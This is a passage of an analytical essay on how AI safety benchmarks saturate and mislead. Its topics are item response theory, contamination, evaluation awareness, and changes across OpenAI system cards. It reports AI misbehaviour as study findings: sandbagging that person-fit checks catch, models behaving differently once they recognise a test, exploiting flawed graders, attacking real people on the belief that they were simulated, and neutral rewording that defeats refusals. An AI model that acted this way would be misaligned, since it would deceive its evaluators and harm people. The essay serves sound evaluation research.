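They also built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
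|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

An error of 0.047 is nearly five points on a scale of 0 to 100. That is accurate enough to detect when training has made a model much less willing to refuse, but not to tell apart two leading models whose full scores differ by two or three points. The gain for contextual harm is also too small to matter much.

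*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a separate study of six safety benchmarks, found that adaptive testing cut the number of items needed about a hundredfold on benchmarks whose items varied widely in discrimination. The reduction was smaller on benchmarks whose items were more alike.

Some of the items that seem most discriminating only look that way by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting their models into two halves and using one half to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figure to 68%, and all their main results use this correction. Their models include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and small versions of GPT-5, but no Claude 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so the best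 items may differ for the leading models of December 2026.

### Answers that don't fit the pattern

IRT also predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass. If a model fails several easy items and passes several very hard ones, its total score may look normal even though its pattern of answers is improbable. Psychometricians measure this improbability with person-fit statistics, which they use to look for cheating and careless answering in human exams.

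Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs differently on a test from how it normally would. The instructions that precede a conversation told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered every item, in others only the model's weakest category of harm, and in others only items with a trigger phrase. They set the alarm threshold to wrongly flag 10% of the 171 ordinary models.

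| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The statistic mostly misses a model that is more cautious everywhere, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. A second check, which compares the model's current ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of those runs. Together the two checks caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. The comparison works only if the model was behaving normally when the earlier estimate was made. There is no such baseline for a model that has been more cautious than it normally would be in every test since its release.

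With a 10% false-alarm rate, most flagged models would also be honest when sandbagging is rare. If 20 of 1,000 models were selectively sandbagging, person-fit would catch about 18 of them and flag 98 honest ones. The tested models were following a plain instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model could vary its answers more cleverly and might be harder to catch.

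The same data can show whether a company has changed the model behind an API, the interface that lets other software use a hosted model. The team queried 16 such services again on 500 items each and compared the answers with stored ones. They identified 13 of 14 distinct models and found two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model under different names. One service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. That 2.0% seems low, since the typical service's answers differed across repeated runs on 25% of TruthfulQA items. Do-Not-Answer is a better benchmark for this purpose, because answers differed across repeated runs on only 2.8% of its items.

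### Familiar prompts

Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and its harmful requests are easy to copy into training data. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates tools that detect prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), states that public prompt-injection sets "almost certainly" appear in the pretraining data of any modern detector. This inference is reasonable because the sets circulate widely, but the evaluation didn't measure it.

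Deleting exact copies of benchmark items from the training data doesn't solve the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions of the items and synthetic data derived from them may remain. The paper is about benchmarks in general, but the point applies especially to safety sets because many of them borrow from one another. StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, takes 25 of its 313 items from AdvBench, so a developer who removes AdvBench from the training data but keeps StrongREJECT still trains on those 25.

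Outsiders can rarely see the training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour, for example by rewording the items. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a study of monitors that look for harm in a model's internal states, reports a median refusal rate of 94% on harmful prompts and 65% after superficial rewording. Training on the original wording would produce such a drop, but so would general sensitivity to wording in a model that had never seen the prompts. A better test would compare a model's results on the public items with its results on new, private items written by the same people to the same instructions.

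A person-fit statistic might help if only one model had trained on the hard items, since that model would pass more of them than expected for its ability. If most developers had trained their models on those items, the items would look easy and the statistic would flag none of the models.

### Alarming words

In many old harmful-request sets, the requests state their harmful purpose very openly. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that alarming phrases such as "without getting caught" recur in AdvBench and HarmBench far more often than they would in requests from people trying to get past a safeguard.

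The repetition also makes the benchmarks smaller than they look. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench items had a near-copy elsewhere in the set. Golchin and Wetter removed near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of the 520 items. If near-copies always get the same result, the standard error for a model that scores 98% is about 1.0 percentage point rather than 0.6. Near-copies also distort IRT estimates, because IRT treats each answer as separate evidence and so counts the same evidence twice.

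To test whether the alarming language was causing the refusals, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request in neutral language while keeping its aim the same. They then gave both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and counted harmful responses.

| Test set | Items | Harmful responses, original | Harmful responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
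| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the third set. The differences are far too large to be noise, and they show that a low rate on the original items is weak evidence of how a model treats the same aims in other words. Golchin and Wetter also conclude that alarming words, more than malicious intent, drive the refusals. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the rewriting also moved some requests out of a real-world setting. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and graded the answers, so any error in how it identified the same aim would have affected both steps. The researchers work at Labelbox, a data vendor that stands to gain if people conclude that the existing datasets are poor.

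*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* tested whether alarming words cause models to refuse harmless requests. One model replaced one or two words in ordinary instructions with violent- or criminal-sounding idioms, jargon or words with double meanings, and a second model checked that the request was still harmless. The median refusal rate was only 4%. In the same study, models refused 5% of harmful requests with a persuasive framing, compared with 65% of those with superficial rewording. Framing therefore seems to matter more than vocabulary, and it may explain part of the effect that Golchin and Wetter found.

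*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on 100 HarmBench requests, either stated outright in a text or split into fragments that the model had to piece together. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b behaved safely in 91% of cases when the request was explicit and in 68–71% when the model had to infer it. The older benchmarks measure whether models refuse explicit harmful requests. That is useful because some people do ask openly, but it doesn't establish that a model resists misuse more broadly.

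### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety score can also rise because models have become more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues argued this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on a range of capability tests into a single score and correlated it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore present general progress in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper advised benchmark makers to report the correlation.

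A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be valid, since more capable models may really be more truthful. But the score would then rise without any work on safety, so a higher score is poor evidence that such work succeeded.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't measure general capability, so they can't test the argument directly, but their results limit how widely it can apply. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated, at 0.01. When two quantities are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with any third quantity add up to at most 1. So if capability correlated with truthfulness at 0.8, its correlation with refusal strictness could be no higher than about 0.6. Abilities on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA were negatively correlated, at −0.56. General progress may well raise some safety scores, but it is unlikely to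 be raising all of them together. Benchmark makers would have to check each test's correlation with capability, and repeat the check as models change.

### Models that recognise a test

All these problems concern the items. Evaluation awareness can make a score misleading even when the items are new, varied and well written.

AISI published its latest evidence on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it was convinced or acted on it. It also needs a comparison with ordinary use, because a model that considers whether it is being tested in most of its real work would get a high figure even if it were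 poor at distinguishing tests from real work.

Counting how often a model writes that it is being evaluated can miss much of its evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

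Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internal states. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a grader scores how strongly the internal evidence links awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for such a link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of awareness on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader needs both to correct the audit's results for awareness.

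An experiment can estimate how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour by varying only what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from the model noticing one. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line, the true effect is larger than 27 points.

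Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across all the tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it still exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task, and peralice tentatively judged that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Its low cheating rate may be due more to recognising traps than to honesty.

Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. How much recognition weakens a good result as evidence of safety depends on whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Suppose a safe model passes an alignment test 99% of the time, and an unsafe one that treats tests like real use passes 40% of the time. A pass is then about 2.5 times as likely from the safe model. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises the test in 96% of runs and behaves like the safe one whenever it does. It then passes about 97% of the time, so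 a pass is almost useless for telling the two models apart. If it recognised the test just as often but didn't change its behaviour, a pass would still be about 2.5 times as likely from the safe model.

Apollo Research, an outside testing company, ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model's outputs mentioned evaluation so often that Apollo was unwilling to conclude much from the result.

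A bad result is harder to dismiss than a good one. In the example, the unsafe model that recognises tests fails only 3.4% of the time, but more than three times as often as the safe one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, though a developer might object that the model misbehaved only because it believed nobody real could be hurt. The paper examines such a case at AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside a cybersecurity test. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

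Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes feeding a new model situations taken from earlier real use and checking its responses for misbehaviour. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, the rate of evaluation awareness was much closer to that of real traffic in these simulations than in traditional tests. The method works less well when the model uses tools such as a browser or a file system, because evaluators have to simulate realistic results for whatever the new model does with them.

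## Release documents: how developers announce that a test is no longer informative

Outsiders rarely get the item-by-item results these methods need, and almost never before a model is released. They get a system card instead. Developers test their models before outsiders can, so a card is often the earliest public sign that a benchmark has stopped being useful. It is good evidence of which tests a developer chose to report, but weaker evidence of why, since the same company picks the tests, runs them and sells the model.

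### From Standard tests to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI used to publish scores on a Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, which measured how often a model avoided producing material that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. OpenAI first announced the evaluation's replacement in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025). It wrote that the Standard set had become "relatively saturated" and no longer provided "a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety. It planned to stop publishing those scores and to report results on a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, which consists of longer conversations resembling real use.

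The scores support this decision. ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 in six of the eight Standard categories and at least 0.988 in the other two, on par with the older o3. On the Production Benchmarks it scored between 0.803 and 0.989, and it scored higher than o3 in all eleven categories.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the notice three weeks later and again covered both sets. Later cards explained less. In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI said only that the earlier tests "had become relatively saturated", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) repeats that clause. These 2026 cards don't include the scores behind the claim.

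OpenAI also changed its description of the new set. In 2025 it called the conversations "representative of production data", but in 2026 it said they represent "challenging examples from production data" and that it built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Either the items changed or the first description was imprecise.

Building a test from older models' failures favours new models. Suppose two models each fail 10% of a large pool of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although they are equally safe. Real test sets draw on the failures of several models, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. OpenAI acknowledges the effect for one of Astra's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It says the lower scores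 of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models.

Hard cases can also miss changes in ordinary use. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI used the deployment simulation described earlier to replay real conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07%. The Production Benchmark score for the same category improved slightly, from 0.944 to 0.948. The predicted rise may be due to chance, since OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing many categories. Still, a developer that relied on the benchmark alone would have had no reason to check for a rise.

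### One card in detail: GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (4 May 2026) shows how much benchmarks can change while keeping familiar names. GPT-5.5 Instant is a fast model for everyday chat, and the main tables compare it with the 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 versions. OpenAI again gives the saturation of the Standard set as its reason for using the Production Benchmarks. Several other changes affect comparisons with scores in earlier cards.

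| Change | Comparison it breaks | What a reader can still compare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" | New "hate" scores with either old category | The four models within the card |
| OpenAI renamed "violence" to "gore" | None, because the test itself stayed the same | The old "violence" series with the new "gore" series, subject to rescoring |
| OpenAI reran older models in their latest versions | New scores with those published at each model's launch | Scores within one table |
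| OpenAI adjusted HealthBench for answer length and updated its code | New scores with all earlier HealthBench scores | Raw or adjusted scores within the card |
| OpenAI reported only professional-level hacking challenges | High-school and collegiate results with anything later | Professional results, if the settings match |

The test is the same, but its new name, "gore", could mislead readers looking for the old "violence" category. The gore score fell from 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.703 for GPT-5.5 Instant, one of only two statistically significant drops among the eight categories. Those readers might instead use the score for "violent illicit behavior", which rose from 0.925 to 0.934.

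Some apparent drops are small in absolute terms. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.943, which is probably a difference of three conversations out of 53, since every extremism score in the May card and the next two cards is a multiple of 1/53 after rounding. OpenAI doesn't mark this drop as significant.

HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria, needed a different kind of repair. A longer answer can meet more criteria without being more useful. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers:

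adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

Adjusting for length reverses the order of two models. GPT-5.2 Instant, whose responses averaged 2,145 characters, drops from a raw score of 51.5 to 50.6, while GPT-5.5 Instant, which averaged 1,922, rises from 50.9 to 51.4. The adjustment seems reasonable, and readers can undo it because OpenAI publishes the raw scores and lengths. The code was also updated, which readers can't undo, so even the raw scores may not match those in older cards.

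### The same models three months later

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to that model's card from 6 August, gives new scores for two of the models in the May card, so each pair of columns below should be nearly identical.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
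| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Self-harm, image input | 0.993 | 0.871 | 0.982 | 0.868 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.924 | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| Prompt injection in connectors | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| HealthBench, length-adjusted | 49.6 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

Only HealthBench stayed the same. OpenAI warns in both cards that values for older models may vary "slightly" from those at launch, but the hate score of GPT-5.5 Instant rose by more than 17 points. A model update probably didn't cause this, because the August table has separate columns for the model's May and June updates. A change in the items, the policy or the grader is more likely.

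These shifts can reverse a conclusion. In the August table, where OpenAI scored both models together, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on hate than GPT-5.5 Instant. Comparing Sol's August score of 0.982 with GPT-5.5 Instant's May score of 0.827 would instead suggest a large improvement. From July onwards, OpenAI warned more strongly that readers should generally not compare scores outside the table with those in it. The warning is right, but it means readers can't use the published cards to follow a model family's safety over several years.

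The prompt-injection test's scores show the whole course of saturation. The test hides malicious instructions in data that a model retrieves through connectors (links to services such as email) and measures how often the model ignores them. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.561. The next three models in the May card scored 0.992, 0.990 and 0.992, so the test went from informative to nearly saturated in one generation. OpenAI still reported it in August, when scores were between 0.998 and 1.000, and deprecated it in September because recent models had saturated it. From GPT-5.2 Instant onwards, the test was useful mainly for detecting regressions.

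### What OpenAI calls saturated

OpenAI uses the word more loosely for the biology tests in the Astra card. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, OpenAI treats a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI runs four tests for this level and compares the scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance. Astra refuses some questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as correct.

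| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals as correct | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | No plan to retire |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | No plan to retire |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | Possibly saturated |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | May be approaching saturation |

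OpenAI is considering retiring the last two. A test on which the best model gets 48%, or at most 63%, isn't saturated in the usual sense unless many of its questions are defective. But it may no longer help OpenAI decide whether models belong at the High level, because once they regularly pass the expert threshold, another pass adds no new evidence. Astra also passed the virology threshold easily, though, and OpenAI plans to keep that test, so the rule behind these decisions isn't clear.

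The upper bound of 90.0% on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions counts 16 refusals as correct; counting them as wrong gives 63.3%. Treating refusals as correct is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but the result doesn't mean that Astra knows 90% of the answers, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

OpenAI gives a third kind of limit for HealthBench, where Astra scored 58.3. It believes the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling", the point beyond which score differences come mostly from errors in the test. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because improvements on that test better predicted improvements on other, held-out tests. This is a better reason to replace a benchmark than a high score, because it concerns what the benchmark can predict. The card doesn't include the data behind this comparison.

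OpenAI also retired two biology tests on which Astra scored far below the thresholds (0.0% against 30%, and 11.3% against 90%). Both tests had validity problems, so their retirement is not a sign of saturation. In one, the model had to find the working protein among five candidates. It wasn't supposed to know that exactly one worked, but a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true", and some earlier versions of the model inferred the number from it. The other test graded DNA designs by a second AI model's predictions, so a higher score might have come from copying that model's mistakes.

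The replacement tests help support OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below the next level, Critical. That level covers models that could help experts develop new and highly dangerous threats, or carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI kept one old test for this level and added three, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. The new tests use unpublished laboratory data, which protects them well against contamination. But OpenAI describes their thresholds as preliminary, set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and there are no earlier scores to show how fast models improve on them.

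### 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on the rebuilt version

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It contains 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gives partial credit for reaching any of 16 stages. A model gets full marks for a flaw if at least one of five attempts ends in arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tried. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 78.5%.

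OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra received the description and patch of a 2023 flaw but failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code. The attack on the test machine was real, but its success reflects memory of published flaws at least as much as skill at exploiting the supplied flaw.

So OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The system card shows Astra's score only in a chart, but the launch post lists it as 39.0%.

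The two percentages measure different things, so the 61-point gap between them can't be read as the effect of contamination. The old score counts the best of five attempts. The new one can't be a simple count of flaws, because 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, so it probably averages over repeated attempts. If Astra had an independent 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). In practice some flaws are much easier than others, so the best-of-five score would fall between 39% and 92%. The new test also covers official Chrome releases, and OpenAI notes that some of its flaws may not permit code execution under the test's limits, which would make a score of 100% impossible.

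The partial credit doesn't explain the gap. Any partial success would have lowered Astra's score below 100%, so it must have achieved code execution on all 41 flaws.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the launch, takes the rebuilt version as proof that the old one no longer discriminated. That is true of the old test at the top of the scale, but the reason OpenAI gives for rebuilding it is contamination. The rebuilt test does separate the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit of 300 turns that had cut its attempts short. Astra's lead is therefore about sevenfold or about threefold, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the flaws.

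New tests can stop being informative almost immediately. OpenAI first reported results on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 tasks on working out what a program does without its source code, in the Astra card. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Later models can still improve on the single-attempt score but have almost no room to improve on the four-attempt score.

### Judgement when the tests run out

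Anthropic had the same problem in April with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Rathod (2026), the model solved every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic decided not to release it because of its cyber capabilities. Rathod describes the decision as a judgement call that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require. The perfect score is consistent with that decision but can't have settled it, because Cybench can't measure ability beyond what its challenges require.

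Developers usually replace an exhausted test with a demonstration. OpenAI retired its older capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, and CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications. Both had become saturated. Besides adopting newer benchmarks, OpenAI had experts watch the model Astra attack real software without giving it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

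This is stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than any score on old flaws. But outsiders have to take more on trust, because OpenAI is withholding the product names and attack details until the makers can fix the flaws. A successful attack proves that the capability exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, since the experts might have chosen a difficult target or stopped too early.

### Signals of retirement, from weak to strong

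Developers seldom publish a formal deprecation, so readers have to infer a test's standing from how a card treats it.

| Signal | Example | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote | OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the rebuilt ExploitBench to a turn limit | One score is doubtful, though the test may be sound |
| New name for a metric | "not_unsafe" became "safe completion rate" in the Astra card | Check whether the definition changed too |
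| Move to an appendix or a secondary section | The GPT-6.2 card has sections of "additional informational assessments" | The result probably counts for less in the developer's decision |
| Silent omission | Personal data is missing from the May 2026 Production Benchmarks | The developer stopped reporting the test there, for an unknown reason |
| Explicit retirement | OpenAI deprecated its connector test as saturated | The developer no longer considers the test useful for its current models |

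The order is only a rough guide. When "not_unsafe" became "safe completion rate", the definition widened from the model's output to its "response and actions". A model that writes a harmless reply while doing something harmful with its tools could pass under the old definition and fail under the new one. The renaming is weak evidence about the old test, but it is a strong reason not to join the two series of scores.

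An appendix can also hold the better version of a test. On 22 September OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix, leaving the old ones in the main text with a note. The headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, are more helpful because they separate the tests used to assess a capability level from the additional ones, so readers can see which results OpenAI based its decision on.

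Developers may reuse a retired test for another purpose. Monorepo-Bench, an internal OpenAI programming test, was becoming too easy to be a useful measure of how well models could speed up AI research. OpenAI still uses it to check whether monitors can detect a model that underperforms on purpose. It suits this use because a deliberate failure stands out on a test the model normally does well on.

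Removals are hardest to interpret when the developer doesn't explain them. In July 2025 the Production Benchmarks included a category for personal data, on which ChatGPT agent scored 0.932. The May 2026 table has no such category, and OpenAI gives no reason there. Saturation seems unlikely at that score. OpenAI may have merged the category into another test, stopped running it, explained its removal in a card published between those dates, or disliked the results, and the missing row is equally consistent with each.

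OpenAI explains some of its omissions, and the reasons vary. It skipped the tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.5 Instant because a more capable related model had already scored below the High level. The Astra launch post gives no scores for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on three biology benchmarks, and a footnote explains that those models refused most of the questions. Without the footnote, a reader might have guessed that the scores were left out because they made either OpenAI or Anthropic look bad.

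Commentary doesn't reliably fill these gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the card section by section but tries to skip results that look as expected. That is reasonable in a review for busy readers, but a routine test could disappear from a card without the review mentioning it. The surest way to find a dropped test is to compare the contents lists of successive cards, then search the cards in between for the test's old name.

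### Cards that change after publication

Developers can change a system card after release. The web version of the Astra card begins with a log of six changes made between 9 and 29 September. Some added information about other products, but others affected how readers should interpret the evidence. OpenAI removed a chart from a section on models that reason about how a test will grade them, and corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had run the tests with an incorrect setting.

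The card now gives Astra's length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional as 64.7. The launch post gives 63.4, probably the score before the correction. OpenAI published both scores for the same model and test, so two careful authors could cite different results. The contents list in OpenAI's launch-day PDF doesn't include a change log, so it doesn't alert readers to a possible correction.

Even translations of the same release document can report different scores. OpenAI's English launch post lists Claude Fable 5's score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as 87.8%, but a copy with Japanese headings lists it as 90.2%.

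A release document can also have more than one address. OpenAI hosts the August update to the GPT-5.6 card both as a PDF on a file server and as a page on its Deployment Safety Hub. Web pages can also include a hidden line that gives their preferred address, which search engines and citation tools often use. In one archived copy of the GPT-6.2 card, that address begins with "localhost", which refers to whatever computer is opening the link. A tool that used this address would store a link that doesn't work for anyone outside OpenAI.

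Outside records of changes help a little. ConductAtlas, a site that logs edits to companies' published documents, recorded a change to the GPT-5 card on 5 September 2026, more than a year after its release. The edit affected only links to related pages, but a reader who knew just that the page had changed would have had to compare the whole text to learn this.

### Tests from outside the company

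OpenAI replaced the deprecated connector test for prompt injection with attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. With Astra, the rate of resisting hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. Astra already scores 99.99% on a related test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, and OpenAI calls that test saturated too. When a developer's own test is nearly saturated, outside evaluators can provide a second measurement.

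Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, ran 1,810 selected attacks from its early 2026 competitions. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a large drop of about threefold. The drop would have been roughly fourteenfold, from about 44% to 3%, if the failure rates in OpenAI's test applied independently to each attempt.

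The two tests use different attacks and setups, so their ratios don't have to match. But OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, and models usually improve most on attacks like those in their training. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against new attackers, and it leaves far more room to measure improvement in the next model.

Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware without planting flaws in them. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Irregular compared both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark, which avoids the problem with OpenAI's May and August scores. The results are less clear when broken down by difficulty.

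| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. The labels may reflect difficulty for a human expert, which isn't always the same as difficulty for a model. Neither model solved any of the seven elite challenges, so those can't distinguish the two, though they may distinguish later models. Irregular's simpler Atomic suite is close to its maximum score, since Astra solved 20 of its 22 challenges at least once.

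An outside score can also differ from the developer's because the two treat refused questions differently. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, leaves refusals out of its calculation, while OpenAI counts them as correct for its upper bound. On the 322 virology questions in OpenAI's test, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong. Leaving them out would make the score about 60%, and counting them as correct makes it 63.1%. SecureBio reported 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra on its own virology test. Unless refusals are treated the same way in both scores, a difference in scoring can be mistaken for a difference in what the model knows.

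## Audits and withdrawals: when a benchmark should no longer be used

System cards seldom explain why a developer dropped a test. OpenAI gave much fuller explanations for two programming benchmarks in 2026, when it published an audit of each. In February it advised other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and use SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

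Programming tests matter for safety because developers have used them as an indicator of dangerous autonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework. If such a test rejects correct solutions, a model looks less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

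### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change to the code. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else, and the model passes the task only if all the tests pass.

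Many of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on the new set had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious defects in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

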